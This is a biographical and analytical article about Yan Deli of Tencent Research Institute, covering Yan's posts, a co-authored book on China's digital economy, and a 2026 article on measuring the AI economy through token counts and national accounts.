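# Yan Deli of Tencent Research Institute: career and published work

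## Posts and affiliations on record

Yan Deli (闫德利) is a Chinese researcher on the digital economy who works for Tencent, the Shenzhen company that runs the messaging service WeChat. Yan has published as a member of Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院), the company's in-house research body for industry, law, economics and public policy. The public record of Yan's career consists only of an author note in a university journal from spring 2020, a publisher's note from January 2021 and the byline of an article dated 27 April 2026, each no longer than a sentence.

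The digital economy is, broadly, economic activity that produces or depends on digital technology and data. In *数字经济与数字生态*, a Peking University lecture, Zhang (2022) quotes the fuller definition from the 2016 G20 summit, which covers activity that uses digitised knowledge and information as a key factor of production, takes place over modern information networks, and uses information and communications technology to raise efficiency and improve the structure of the economy.

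That wording could cover almost any firm with a computer, so estimates of the total differ widely. The narrow official count, in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025), covers only core industries such as electronics manufacturing and software. Their value added (the value of their output minus that of the goods and services they bought to produce it) was 14.1 trillion yuan in 2024, or 10.5% of GDP. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), also counts output that it credits to digital technology in other industries, including farming and ordinary manufacturing. Its *中国数字经济发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026) gives a total of 59.2 trillion yuan for 2024, or 43.8% of GDP.

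### Tencent Research Institute

Guo Kaitian, a Tencent senior vice president with a law degree, led the formation of the institute and chairs it. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's profile *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*, he joined Tencent in 2002 and took on public policy, legal affairs, information security, marketing and public relations, among other duties, in September 2007.

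Si Xiao, who uses the English name Jason Si, runs the institute as its dean. CUHK Law's *Jason 个人信息*, a July 2026 biography from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes him as a Tencent vice president with overall charge of the company's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology. His older titles show the overlap between institute and company more plainly. Stanford Law School's *Digital Economy Best Practices Conference 2019* lists him as dean of the institute, general manager of Public Strategy Research and director of public policy. The institute therefore looks much more like a department of Tencent than an independent think tank, though its researchers may well be candid.

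The Chinese menu on Tencent Research Institute's website divides its research into law and policy, digital society, and industrial economy. Yan's subjects belong under industrial economy. The menu appears above the institute's *宏观经济增长框架中的数据生产要素* (2020), an essay about data as a factor of production in theories of economic growth, which ran in a series called "Penguin Economics", after the company's mascot. The institute's English site lists two research headings, "Law & Policy" and "Internet Industry and Economy", alongside a project called Tech for Good, which Si started.

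Some of Tencent Research Institute's work is close to academic economics. In a 2021 project with the Institute of Industrial Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, it compared the digital industries of China, the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The team used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from and sells to the others, to estimate value added and each country's place in international supply chains. Computer and electronics manufacturing played a larger role in China and South Korea, while telecoms and IT services played a larger role in the United States. Germany and Japan were in between.

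Other work is closer to the company's business. The institute compiles a Digital China Index, and Tencent (2020) announced that year's edition at its own Global Digital Ecosystem Summit, where it also presented plans to help companies with their "digital upgrades". The index had grown 73.2% in 2019. That figure may be sound, but it also suited Tencent's interest in selling cloud services.

The institute also brings officials and executives together. According to Huanqiu's *新基建推动产业互联网驶入快车道* (2020), it co-hosted a seminar on 24 March 2020 on "new infrastructure", the Chinese policy term for 5G networks, data centres and similar investments, and what it would do for the industrial internet. The industrial internet (产业互联网) here means firms, schools, hospitals and government bodies using the internet in their own operations, as opposed to shopping, games and video for consumers. The guests included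 Li Yizhong, a former head of MIIT, and Li Ying, a serving MIIT official, alongside Tencent's head of cloud and industry business, Tang Daosheng, and Si Xiao. Huanqiu does not name Yan among the guests, but three weeks later Yan and a government economist submitted an article on the same two subjects.

### The biographical notes

The earliest of the three notes is in Tian and Yan (2020), *新基建和产业互联网* ("New infrastructure and the industrial internet"), published in the social science journal of Shandong University, which received the manuscript on 14 April 2020. The note describes Yan as 腾讯研究院高级研究员 ("senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute") and gives a Beijing address. The co-author, Tian Jietang, was deputy head of the innovation department at the Development Research Center of the State Council, China's cabinet. Both descriptions appear in a single footnote, so Tian's government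 post could be mistaken for Yan's.

Yan was already working on the industrial internet by the middle of 2019. Tian and Yan take their definition of it from an article that Yan alone published that year in the magazine *互联网天地*, on what the term means and why the industrial internet arose. The citation does not show who employed Yan at the time.

Yan's Tencent affiliation, which the journal discloses, is relevant to reading the 2020 article. Tian and Yan credit Tencent with starting the wave of interest in the industrial internet through its September 2018 strategy. Their worked examples are both Tencent products: an AI system that inspects composite aircraft parts, and another that finds defects in display panels and, they report, halved labour costs. They recommend that the government subsidise firms' digital upgrades or give smaller firms something like innovation vouchers to spend on them.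 A cloud provider such as Tencent would gain from either. They also argue that new infrastructure may do little to raise GDP directly, which was not a popular view in the spring of 2020, so the article is not simply promotion for Tencent.

The fullest of the notes came nine months later, in *The Chinese Digital Economy*, which Ma, Meng and Yan wrote with Wang Hualei and Palgrave Macmillan published in January 2021. It lists three roles for Yan, of which only the first is evidence of a full-time job: Senior Research Fellow of Tencent Research Institute, part-time professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, and member of MIIT's expert committee on information and communication economics.

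"Senior Research Fellow" is very probably a translation of 高级研究员, the title in the Shandong journal. The institute uses it for staff researchers in fields well beyond economics, although the English suggests a university fellowship, perhaps a temporary one. Jeff Jianfeng Cao, a colleague with the same English title, works on AI ethics, platform regulation and data protection, according to a World Economic Forum profile. Nothing in either case suggests that the holder manages other people.

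Cao also holds several outside positions, including a guest professorship at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and a seat on an AI ethics committee. Si Xiao holds even more, at universities in Wuhan, Beijing and Hong Kong. Yan's professorship at Beijing Jiaotong, a public university that began in railway training, fits this pattern. Chinese universities commonly give part-time professorships to practitioners, who lecture or help supervise students while keeping their main jobs. Such a title shows that a university valued the connection, but it is not a chair and does not imply that Yan studied there. Palgrave doesn't give the school within the university or the dates of the appointment.

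The committee seat is the role most open to misreading. MIIT oversees telecoms and the internet industry, which makes it one of the regulators that matter most to Tencent. Members of a ministry's expert committee give advice, and they do so while working for somebody else. A profile of another researcher, in ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond*, shows how the two things normally appear side by side. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, first gives Xin Yongfei's job, vice director of the policy and economy research department at CAICT, and then separately lists Xin's memberships of expert advisory groups, one of them under an MIIT committee. Xin's employer happened to be a body under the ministry. Yan's was a company that the ministry regulates. (The groups are not known to be the same as Yan's committee.)

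Yan's seat on the committee suggests that somebody at MIIT thought a Tencent researcher's views on the economics of the sector were worth having. It is not evidence that Yan has ever worked for MIIT or CAICT. It is less clear how much influence the committee's advice has or how often the committee meets.

The 2020 journal note lists neither outside role, but the journal gives only each author's main post, while Palgrave had room for more. The omission therefore doesn't show that Yan acquired both roles between April 2020 and January 2021. The 2021 note is the only dated evidence for either role, so Yan may no longer hold them.

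Yan's latest post on record is "Senior Expert at Tencent", from the byline of a 27 April 2026 article about measuring the AI economy. Since 2021, "expert" has replaced "research fellow" in Yan's title, and the listed affiliation has changed from Tencent Research Institute to Tencent.

There is only weak evidence that the title "Senior Expert" marks a promotion, though that is the obvious reading. The Chinese title behind it is not on record. It could be 高级专家 or 资深专家, since either might be translated as "Senior Expert". It is less likely to be the old 高级研究员, because 研究员 means "researcher" and "expert" would be an odd translation. Yan's Chinese title has therefore probably changed too, but the new one need not be higher. The change may reflect a move to another team or a company-wide change in what Tencent calls its specialists.

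Other Tencent staff use the same English title. ReThink's conference biography *Zi Li* describes its subject as Tencent's Senior Expert in Sustainable Development, a planner who works on technology, geopolitics and climate change and was previously a research fellow at Alibaba. The title is evidently not limited to Yan or to people who study the digital economy. The biography doesn't give the title's rank, so it doesn't show whether Yan's change was a promotion.

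The missing word "institute" is just as hard to interpret. Yan may have moved to another part of Tencent, or an editor may equally have shortened the affiliation for foreign readers, who know the company but have mostly never heard of its research arm. The institute is part of Tencent, so "at Tencent" would be accurate either way. It is safe to say only that Yan was at Tencent Research Institute in the spring of 2020 and at Tencent in April 2026, with no sign of another employer in between.

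No reliable source gives Yan's education, any employer before Tencent, or the date Yan joined the company. Palgrave mentions doctorates for two of Yan's co-authors, Meng Zhaoli and Wang Hualei, but not for Yan. This doesn't establish that Yan has none, because Palgrave also leaves out the degree of another co-author, Tencent's chief executive Ma Huateng.

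## Co-authored books and reports

*The Chinese Digital Economy*, the source of that author note, is the only book on record that credits Yan. It lists its authors as Ma Huateng, Meng Zhaoli, Yan and Wang Hualei, in that order. It has 225 pages in twelve chapters and looks closer to a policy handbook than to academic economics. Palgrave recommends it to governments and companies as a "clear blueprint" for their digital strategies.

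Ma, who uses the English name Pony, founded Tencent in 1998 with a classmate, Zhang Zhidong. In 2017 he was a deputy from Guangdong to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, according to China Daily's *Voices from the two sessions* (2017). Meng had been chief economist and a vice president of Tencent Research Institute, but by 2021 was president of a finance research institute at JD.com, the online retailer. Wang was a senior engineer at the National Industrial Information Security Development and Research Centre, a body under MIIT, and is the only one of the four whose note mentions no Tencent post.

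EconPapers, an online index of economics research, lists all four authors at Tencent Research Institute. According to Palgrave's notes, this is wrong for Wang and out of date for Meng. Whoever entered the book probably gave every author the same affiliation, so the entry doesn't help date Yan's time at the institute.

The editors, Guo Kaitian and Si Xiao, are the institute's chairman and dean. The British Library lists them as "edited-in-chief", presumably a translation of 主编. In Chinese publishing, a 主编's role can range from supervising every page to contributing little more than a name.

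### The Chinese original

Palgrave published the book, but the copyright line reads "CITIC Press Corporation 2021", which suggests that the English text is a translation of a title from CITIC Press, a large Beijing publisher. The original is almost certainly 数字经济:中国创新增长新动能 ("The digital economy: new momentum for China's innovation and growth"), which CITIC published in 2017. Palgrave gives no Chinese title, but its blurb calls the digital economy a "new driving force for China's innovation and growth", which matches the Chinese subtitle almost word for word.

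If this is right, the book mostly reflects Yan's opinions from about 2017 rather than 2021. Yan would also have been writing with senior people from the institute in 2017, three years before the Shandong journal's note. That doesn't prove Yan already worked there, since Wang was also a co-author and apparently never worked there.

It is unclear what the English edition changed. Palgrave's page mentions no translator, revision or new chapter. The chapter titles changed slightly before publication. The British Library's catalogue record, based on advance data, lists chapter 2 as "The Digital Economy Is the New Driving Force for Development", but it was published as *Digital Economy as a New Driver for Growth* (2021). This looks like a polished translation and doesn't suggest that the authors updated their evidence.

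### The argument

The central claim, in Palgrave's wording, is that "Internet" is the means and the digital economy is the result. The odd quotation marks around "Internet" may be left over from the Chinese term 互联网+, "Internet Plus", with the plus sign lost in translation. Ma used that term when he made the same claim to reporters on 5 March 2018. According to China Daily's *马化腾:“数字中国”是目标* (2018), he called Internet Plus the method, the digital economy the result, and a "digital China" the goal.

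The "plus" in Internet Plus means applying the internet to an existing industry, such as banking, farming or health care. On this view, the whole economy becomes the digital economy as older industries adopt the internet, so most of the gains should come from firms outside the internet sector rather than from companies like Tencent.

Ma and colleagues develop that idea in the book's four parts. The first defines the digital economy and presents it as a new source of growth. The second covers the infrastructure that has to be in place beforehand. Besides networks, this includes digital literacy and the development of the technologies themselves, each of which has its own chapter. The order is sensible, because a factory can't run its stock control online without a reliable connection and staff who can use the software.

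The third part covers the industries that are supposed to benefit, with chapters on manufacturing, the "real economy", public services and finance. The last part contains recommendations, with one chapter on problems and solutions, one for companies and one for government.

Putting infrastructure first is consistent with the article Yan wrote with Tian Jietang in 2020, even though they doubted that new infrastructure would do much for GDP directly. If the return on a data centre comes mainly from the businesses that use it, then building one adds little by itself, and growth has to come from what the third part of the book covers.

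The weakest step in the argument is probably the inference that the digital economy drives growth because it is large. Institute figures from the same period illustrate this. China Daily's *China rocketing on information superhighway* (2017) cites a Tencent Research Institute report that put the digital economy at 30.61% of China's GDP in 2016 and credited it with 2.8 million new jobs. In November 2017, Ma called it a "core engine" of growth and put its size at 22.6 trillion yuan, according to China Daily's *Digital economy 'a core engine' in China* (2017).

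Numbers like these count all activity classified as digital, including any that would have happened anyway. If a shoe shop moves its sales online, a broad count of the digital economy goes up even if the shop sells no more shoes. To show that the internet drives growth, one would need to compare firms or regions that adopted it with similar ones that didn't, and rule out that the adopters were already growing faster.

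### The real economy chapter

The book's thesis is easiest to test in Chapter 7, *Vigorously Promoting the Digital Transformation of the Real Economy* (2021). "Real economy" (实体经济) is a Chinese policy term for the production of goods and ordinary services, as opposed to finance and speculation. The chapter's premise is that the digital transformation of the real economy is far from complete and should be sped up.

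In 2021, Tencent Research Institute and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences compared five countries using input-output tables, which should show manufacturers buying a lot of software and online services if they rely heavily on them. The team found that the links between digital and traditional industries were not close. Digital services went mostly to other service industries and much less to manufacturing, even when the team looked only at high-tech manufacturing. Germany, Japan and South Korea did better than the United States on these measures.

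The institute took the weak links as a sign that China should push harder, and it recommended continuing a government campaign to move firms onto cloud services and get them using data and AI. But weak links after decades of computing could also mean that many manufacturers don't find these products worth the money. The team offered two other explanations: the state of the technology in the years the data covered, and the movement of factories out of some rich countries. Input-output data also lag by several years, so the tables may have missed recent adoption.

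In Tencent's Digital China Index for 2020, the digital industry component rose 91.3% in 2019, the fastest of the four, and accounted for more than 40% of the growth in the whole index. Cloud adoption rose 118%. These figures are compatible with the academic result, because something can double in a year and still be small. The level matters more than the growth rate for chapter 7's premise, and the input-output study is better evidence of the level.

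### Ma's 2017 proposal

A good part of Palgrave's short biography of Ma is about his 2017 proposal to the legislature, *Suggestions on Vigorously Developing Digital Economy and Promoting the Strategy of Internet Powerful Country*. Unlike a bill, a suggestion of this kind requires only a reply from the responsible department.

On 7 March, China Daily (2017) listed Ma's subjects for that year, with the digital economy first, ahead of the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Bay Area, children's safety online, personal data, digital culture, and big data and cloud computing. Several of these are close to Tencent's business. Ma wanted tax rebates and easier entry from Hong Kong to help firms keep skilled staff in the Bay Area, where Tencent has its headquarters. He also asked for support for digital content and its export, which would include video games.

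China's leadership had already chosen to develop the digital economy when Ma backed it. Zhang traces the "Internet power" strategy in the proposal's title (网络强国) to a Communist Party plenum in 2015, and says Xi Jinping urged faster development of the digital economy at a Politburo session in October 2016. The premier's annual work report first used the term on 5 March 2017, two days before China Daily's list. Ma may still have influenced how officials understood the digital economy, and the means-and-result formula was a convenient way to connect it with Internet Plus, which he had proposed in 2015.

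The book reads like a longer version of the proposal, with the same subject and first author. If the 2017 date for the Chinese edition is right, it also appeared in the same year. Ma's slogans, too, seem to have been a company effort. Shenzhen Government Online (2019) quotes a speaker at an IT summit, presumably from Tencent, who recalled that "we" put forward Internet Plus in 2015 and began to talk about the digital economy in 2017. A staff economist such as Yan would have been a natural choice to expand a few pages of suggestions into twelve chapters, but there is no direct evidence of who did what.

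### Credit and company interest

Springer, Palgrave's parent group, credits chapters 2 and 7 to all four authors jointly, and Palgrave doesn't attribute the others to individual authors. Yan was writing about the industrial internet by 2019, but that interest could just as well have started after the book, so it doesn't establish that Yan wrote the two chapters on manufacturing and the real economy.

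The order of names follows rank within Tencent, from the chief executive to a vice president of the institute to a senior researcher, with the outsider last. It isn't alphabetical, since Wang would then come before Yan. Third place is therefore weak evidence about how much Yan wrote.

*The Chinese Sharing Economy* (2021), a companion volume about services such as ride-hailing and short-term lets, also has Ma as first author, but with different co-authors, Zhang Xiaorong, Sun Yi and Cai Xiongshan. Tencent's e-book site credits *China at Your Fingertips*, a book on the mobile internet, to "Ma Huateng and others" without naming the others. According to the site, Ma led the writing, with extensive research from the institute.

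Ma is an author of each book, while his co-authors change with the subject, as one would expect if the co-authors did most of the drafting. It therefore seems likely that Yan wrote a substantial share of *The Chinese Digital Economy*, though two or three books are limited evidence. The opinions in it may not all be Yan's, because a researcher would have had a hard time disagreeing with the chief executive about policy in a book with Ma's name at the front.

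Tencent has a clear interest in this book. The editors, Guo and Si, both handled public policy for the company, which included dealing with the government that the book advises. Palgrave promotes the book as exploring how regulators "work hand-in-hand with companies such as Tencent". Tencent also sells to the industries covered in the third part. In September 2020 it listed manufacturing, finance and municipal services among the sectors it was helping to digitise, and said it would invest 10 billion yuan in helping smaller firms.

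That overlap is weak evidence, since any book on the subject would cover manufacturing and finance. It is more suggestive that none of the twelve chapter titles mentions competition, the market power of large platforms, or privacy, the topics on which a regulator and Tencent would be most likely to disagree. Chapter 10, on problems and solutions, may cover some of them. Ma was certainly aware of privacy, since his own 2017 list included personal data.

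The book seems to have had little influence on economists writing in English. EconPapers lists one citation, but its index is incomplete, and a reader in China would cite the Chinese edition.

### Institute reports

Yan is not named as an author of any other book or any Tencent report on record. The list is surprisingly short for someone with Yan's job, partly because the institute often publishes under its own name, as it did with the Digital China Index. The only person with a documented role in the index is Si Xiao, who organised its compilation, according to CUHK Law. Yan's subject makes a contribution plausible, but that is not enough to list the index among Yan's works. The same is true of the 2017 report that was the source of the 30.61% figure.

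When the institute does name people, Yan isn't always among them. The 2021 five-country study credits two advisers, Si and Li Xiaohua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and four researchers, of whom Wu Xuliang and Chen Weixuan came from Tencent Research Institute. Yan does not appear, although the study was about measuring the digital economy, the topic of Yan's later work. (Wu's title there is 资深专家, or "senior expert", so Yan could have become a "Senior Expert" by 2026 without leaving the institute.)

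## The 2026 article on measuring the AI economy

Five years after the book, Yan had turned from the digital economy to AI. The article of 27 April 2026, *智能经济的内涵、特征和规模测算* ("The meaning, features and measurement of the intelligent economy"), is about 智能经济, the Chinese policy term for economic activity related to AI. Yan covers the history of the term, uses figures on AI use to correct some popular claims about China's position, and asks how to measure the size of the AI economy. Yan doubts that existing statistical methods can do this.

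### The term and its translation

Yan traces the term from a 1990 paper to the State Council's 2017 plan for AI, and then to the Government Work Report of March 2026, the premier's annual statement to the legislature. Lei (2026), in an article on rural development, confirms that Premier Li Qiang's report of 5 March was the first to call for a "new form of the intelligent economy" (智能经济新形态). Yan's article appeared less than eight weeks later, when officials and companies had little agreement on what the new slogan covered. "Digital economy" was probably a similarly new and unsettled slogan in 2017.

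The phrase dates back to at least the 1990 paper. That paper predates today's language models, so the phrase's meaning has presumably changed a good deal since.

Yan would translate 智能经济 as "AI economy", but Chinese economists writing in 2026 haven't settled on an English version. *Research on the Evolutionary Path, Connotative Characteristics, and Fundamental Laws of the AI Economy* (Xu and Chen, 2026) also uses "AI economy". *Research progress and future prospects of the smart economy* (Cheng, Xia and Yang, 2026) uses "smart economy", and *数据、算法、算力要素赋能智能经济的理论逻辑与实践路径* (Feng, 2026) uses the literal "intelligent economy".

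Translating 智能经济 as "AI economy" rather than "intelligent economy" affects what people include. Huawei's undated report *智能经济* defines the intelligent economy as a merger of 5G, AI, the internet of things and other new technologies. On that definition, a network of soil sensors could qualify even if no AI analysed the readings, whereas "AI economy" would exclude it. "AI economy" is also clearer, since 智能 is the second half of 人工智能, "artificial intelligence", and an English reader could easily take "intelligent economy" to mean a cleverly run economy.

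Feng, Lei and Huawei all describe the intelligent economy as a later or more advanced stage of the digital economy. If they are right, anyone who wants to measure the intelligent economy also faces the old dispute about where the digital economy ends.

### Tokens, atoms and bits

Counting AI use directly appears to avoid that dispute. AI models process text, images and sound by splitting them into units called tokens, and AI companies often charge per token. Yan treats the token as the basic unit of AI, comparing it to the atoms that make up physical goods and the bits that make up digital information.

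Tokens work less well than bits for measurement. A bit is the same at every company, but the number of tokens in a page depends on the model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Each tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary of text fragments, usually ones that were common in the text its developers used to build it. If one tokeniser uses two tokens for each Chinese character and another has a whole two-character word in its vocabulary, the first turns that word into four tokens and the second into one.

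Bits don't measure economic value either, since an hour of video takes up far more of them than a contract worth millions.

### What the token figures show

Yan's largest figure is China's total use, more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. Google reported the equivalent of 43 trillion a day in October 2025, or about 1.3 quadrillion over 30 days. OpenRouter, which gives software developers a single connection to many companies' models, handled 3.86 trillion. Of that, 1.85 trillion was Chinese, which presumably means traffic to models from Chinese developers.

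Yan is right that OpenRouter's total is about 9% of Google's and that its Chinese part is 1.3% of China's national total. Chinese models have 48% of OpenRouter's traffic, so someone who looked only at OpenRouter might wrongly conclude that they handle nearly half of the world's AI use. Yan concludes that the platform is a poor guide to how much AI a country uses.

There is good reason to expect this, because OpenRouter mainly suits developers who want to compare models or switch between them. People who ask questions in a phone app or read AI summaries above search results normally have no contact with it, and large companies can buy directly from a model's developer. Developers who shop around are also likely to care about price, which would favour cheap models.

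It is much less clear that the three totals are comparable. Besides using different tokenisers, providers may differ in what they count:

- Some totals may include the text that users send in as well as the text that the model writes back. In a long conversation the model may process the earlier messages again at every turn, which adds many more tokens.
- A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can use thousands of tokens on a question that another model answers in fifty.
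- Images and video have no natural division into words, and developers choose how finely to cut them.
- A national total could count the same request twice if both the company that runs an app and the company that supplies its model report it.

Google's figure is also five months older than China's, and AI use was growing quickly. If the OpenRouter figure is from spring 2026, 9% probably overstates OpenRouter's size relative to Google at the time.

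These problems barely weaken Yan's conclusion about OpenRouter. Even if China's true total were a tenth of the reported figure, OpenRouter's Chinese part would still be only 13% of it. The comparison between China and Google is less reliable. China's total is a little over three times Google's, but different counting rules and five months of growth could account for much of the difference. The figures therefore don't show that China uses three times as much AI as Google supplies.

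### Exporting electricity

Yan applies the same figures to the idea that China exports electricity by selling tokens. Data centres use power to produce tokens, so a foreign customer who buys them is in a sense buying Chinese electricity. Yan thinks the idea is overstated because the Chinese part of OpenRouter's token traffic is so small compared with China's domestic token use.

The conclusion is very likely right, but the 1.3% is weak support for it. If OpenRouter is a poor guide to national use, it is also a poor guide to exports. Foreign customers can buy directly from Chinese developers, and OpenRouter's figures would miss those sales. The figures could also overstate exports, because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models. An American company can run a Chinese model on American power, and OpenRouter could count those tokens as Chinese even though they export no Chinese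 electricity.

A rough energy calculation is more convincing. If each token takes ten joules, which is probably too generous, 1.85 trillion tokens a day would need about 5 million kilowatt-hours, or 1.9 billion a year. That is about 0.02% of the roughly 10 trillion kilowatt-hours China consumes each year. If actual exports were ten times the Chinese part of OpenRouter's traffic, the share would be 0.2%.

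The phrase "exporting electricity" also leaves out most of what the customer pays for, including the chips and the work of training the model. China might one day earn a lot from selling tokens abroad, but it would be selling a computing service, with electricity as one of the costs.

Yan's scepticism makes the article more credible, because Tencent sells cloud and AI services and could benefit from claims that Chinese models are taking over the world market.

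### From use to value

Even perfectly comparable token counts would measure only use. A token in a limerick counts the same as one in an analysis of a drug trial. When prices fall, token counts can also rise while revenue drops. If a provider cuts its price by 90% and its customers then use five times as many tokens, its revenue falls by half.

GDP statistics use value added, and Yan identifies two obstacles to measuring it for AI. The first is that companies build AI into products that already existed. In its January 2026 report on the AI industry, CAICT similarly describes large models as deeply embedded in software tools. Suppose an office software company adds a writing assistant and raises its subscription price by 10%. One could attribute the extra 10% to AI. But if the company doesn't change the price and the assistant only stops customers from leaving, that method attributes no value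 to AI.

The second obstacle is that AI shares chips and data centres with other uses. The same server might run a language model in the morning and process video in the afternoon. An accountant could divide its costs by hours, electricity or revenue from each job, and each method would give a different result.

Yan cites Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on AI as an enabling technology, one whose benefits come largely from its use in other industries. In *智能计算技术的历史性突破与巨大挑战*, Li (2025) also writes that mainstream AI can be seen, from one angle, as "intelligent computing technology". This makes Yan's second obstacle seem fairly fundamental, because there may be no natural line between AI and the rest of computing.

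Yan also cites British and Chinese figures for the AI industry. Industry totals are easier to produce because one can start from a list of AI companies, but a hospital that uses AI to read scans won't be on the list. A total also depends on whether it counts revenue or value added. If a developer sells access to its model for 100 yuan and an app company resells it inside a product for 150, their combined revenue is 250 yuan. Value added is at most 150, because the app company added only 50.

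### What a boundary does

Estimates of the digital economy's size depend heavily on what they count as part of it. CAICT's total for 2024 is 45 trillion yuan higher than the statistics bureau's, mostly because the two use different definitions. The gap equals a third of the Chinese economy.

The bureau's approach follows from its classification, *数字经济及其核心产业统计分类（2021）*. The bureau picked out the industries on the existing national list that supply digital products or otherwise fit its definition of the digital economy, and regrouped them. It therefore already collects most of the data it needs. The classification also has a category for efficiency gains in other industries, such as farming, but that category lies outside the core. CAICT's wider total requires estimating how much of a farm's or a steelworks' output is due to digital technology.

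北大汇丰智库 (2026), a think tank at Peking University's HSBC Business School, estimated the digital economy at 34.4 trillion yuan in 2025, between the other two totals. Of this, 15.9 trillion came from the information and communications industry and 18.5 trillion from digitalisation in the rest of the economy.

| Estimate | Year | What it covers | Trillion yuan | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics bureau | 2024 | Core industries | 14.09 | 10.5% |
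| 北大汇丰智库 | 2025 | Information and communications industry, plus digitalisation elsewhere | 34.4 | 24.5% |
| CAICT | 2024 | Digital industries, plus output credited to digital technology elsewhere | 59.2 | 43.8% |

The estimates of the core are fairly close, at 14.09 trillion yuan in 2024 and 15.9 trillion a year later. Almost all the difference is in the value attributed to digital technology in other industries. If CAICT's total contains a core the size of the bureau's, that part is about 45 trillion yuan, well over twice the Peking University figure.

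Growth rates seem to depend less than totals do on where the boundary is drawn. CAICT estimates that the digital economy grew by 9.69% in 2024 before adjusting for inflation, and 北大汇丰智库 estimates growth of 9.1% in 2025. Two estimates for different years are weak evidence, but it would make sense for people who study AI to trust trends within one series more than any single total.

The wide totals have critics in China. The magazine 数字经济 (2025) urged caution about claims of the digital economy's share of GDP, because activity outside the core industries is very hard to separate from traditional business. It advised government departments to rely on the statistics bureau's figures.

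A sensible middle boundary for AI might look like the one Bukht and Heeks drew for digital technology in *Defining, Conceptualising and Measuring the Digital Economy*. They start with a narrow digital sector that produces the basic goods and services. Their "digital economy" adds businesses whose output comes "solely or primarily" from digital technologies, and a wider scope still covers the use of those technologies across all industries. The middle boundary would include a company that sells an AI tutor but not a bank that uses AI to catch fraud, since the bank would still be a bank without AI.

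An estimate can be broader than even the widest of these. Huawei puts the value of the intelligent economy in 2030 at $18.8 trillion, but only $9.1 trillion of that is higher productivity. The rest is $5.2 trillion of social benefits, such as safer workplaces and time saved by consumers, and $4.5 trillion of environmental benefits. The social and environmental benefits may well be real, but GDP leaves most such benefits out, so quoting the total as a share of GDP would be misleading. Huawei also sells much of the equipment the forecast depends on.

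### Is a measurable AI no revolution?

Yan ends by claiming that AI would not be a real revolution if existing methods could measure it. On this view, a technology that changes how the economy works will also no longer fit the categories statisticians made for the old economy.

This argument has some merit. Software had been spreading through business for decades before the international standard for national accounts classified it as investment in 1993. GDP also misses much of the benefit of free services, including free chatbots.

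Electricity is a difficult case for Yan. Power companies metered it and sold it by the kilowatt-hour, so anyone could measure the industry with ordinary methods, and it was still a revolution. Those methods missed its effects outside the industry, such as factories being able to rearrange their machines once they no longer needed a central steam engine. The claim is plausible if "AI" means all of its effects on the economy, but false if it means only the industry that sells AI.

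Statisticians also have more options than the claim suggests. One is a satellite account, a set of statistics that measures an activity spread over many industries. It is kept alongside the main national accounts and doesn't change them. Tourism is the standard example. Restaurants serve both tourists and locals, so statisticians use surveys to estimate the tourists' share of restaurant sales. They do the same for hotels, airlines and other industries, then add up the value added from sales to tourists.

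In *数字经济全口径增加值核算方法研究*, Ren, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a similar method for the whole digital economy, including the part outside the core industries. They use the bureau's 2021 classification as a guide and obtain the method's coefficients from special surveys. They tried it on Chongqing, a municipality in south-west China, and judged it practical enough for other regions to use.

That is decent evidence against the problem being hopeless, though AI would be harder to measure. Tourists know they are tourists, but a firm may have no idea how much of its output depends on an AI feature inside software it rents, so a survey could collect many confident guesses.

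Another option is to build an index instead of estimating a total in yuan. In *中国智能经济高质量发展水平测度与障碍因子识别*, Xiao (2026) did this for 30 provinces from 2015 to 2024, using indicators for innovation, coordination, green development, openness and sharing. An index like this can rank provinces and track them over time, but it can't show what AI contributes to GDP. It is also debatable whether green development and openness measure AI at all.

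Yan's claim is best read as a warning that early estimates will probably miss a lot. It is not much use as a test of whether AI is revolutionary, because a low estimate could always be blamed on bad methods. Nor is the difficulty of measuring AI evidence that its effects are large. 北大汇丰智库 found that in most industries digital inputs did more to displace other inputs than to raise productivity. If the AI economy were defined to include everything AI touches, estimates of its size would hide that sort of result.

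### Other signed work and AI governance

The article takes no position on AI safety or regulation. Yan's other signed articles on record, the 2019 magazine piece and the 2020 article with Tian Jietang, are both about the industrial internet. There is no interview or second article from 2025 or 2026 that gives Yan's views on AI risk, so those views are unknown.

The article doesn't discuss safety, but this means little, because an article about economic statistics has no particular need to, and others at Tencent Research Institute have worked on that subject, such as Yan's colleague Jeff Jianfeng Cao.
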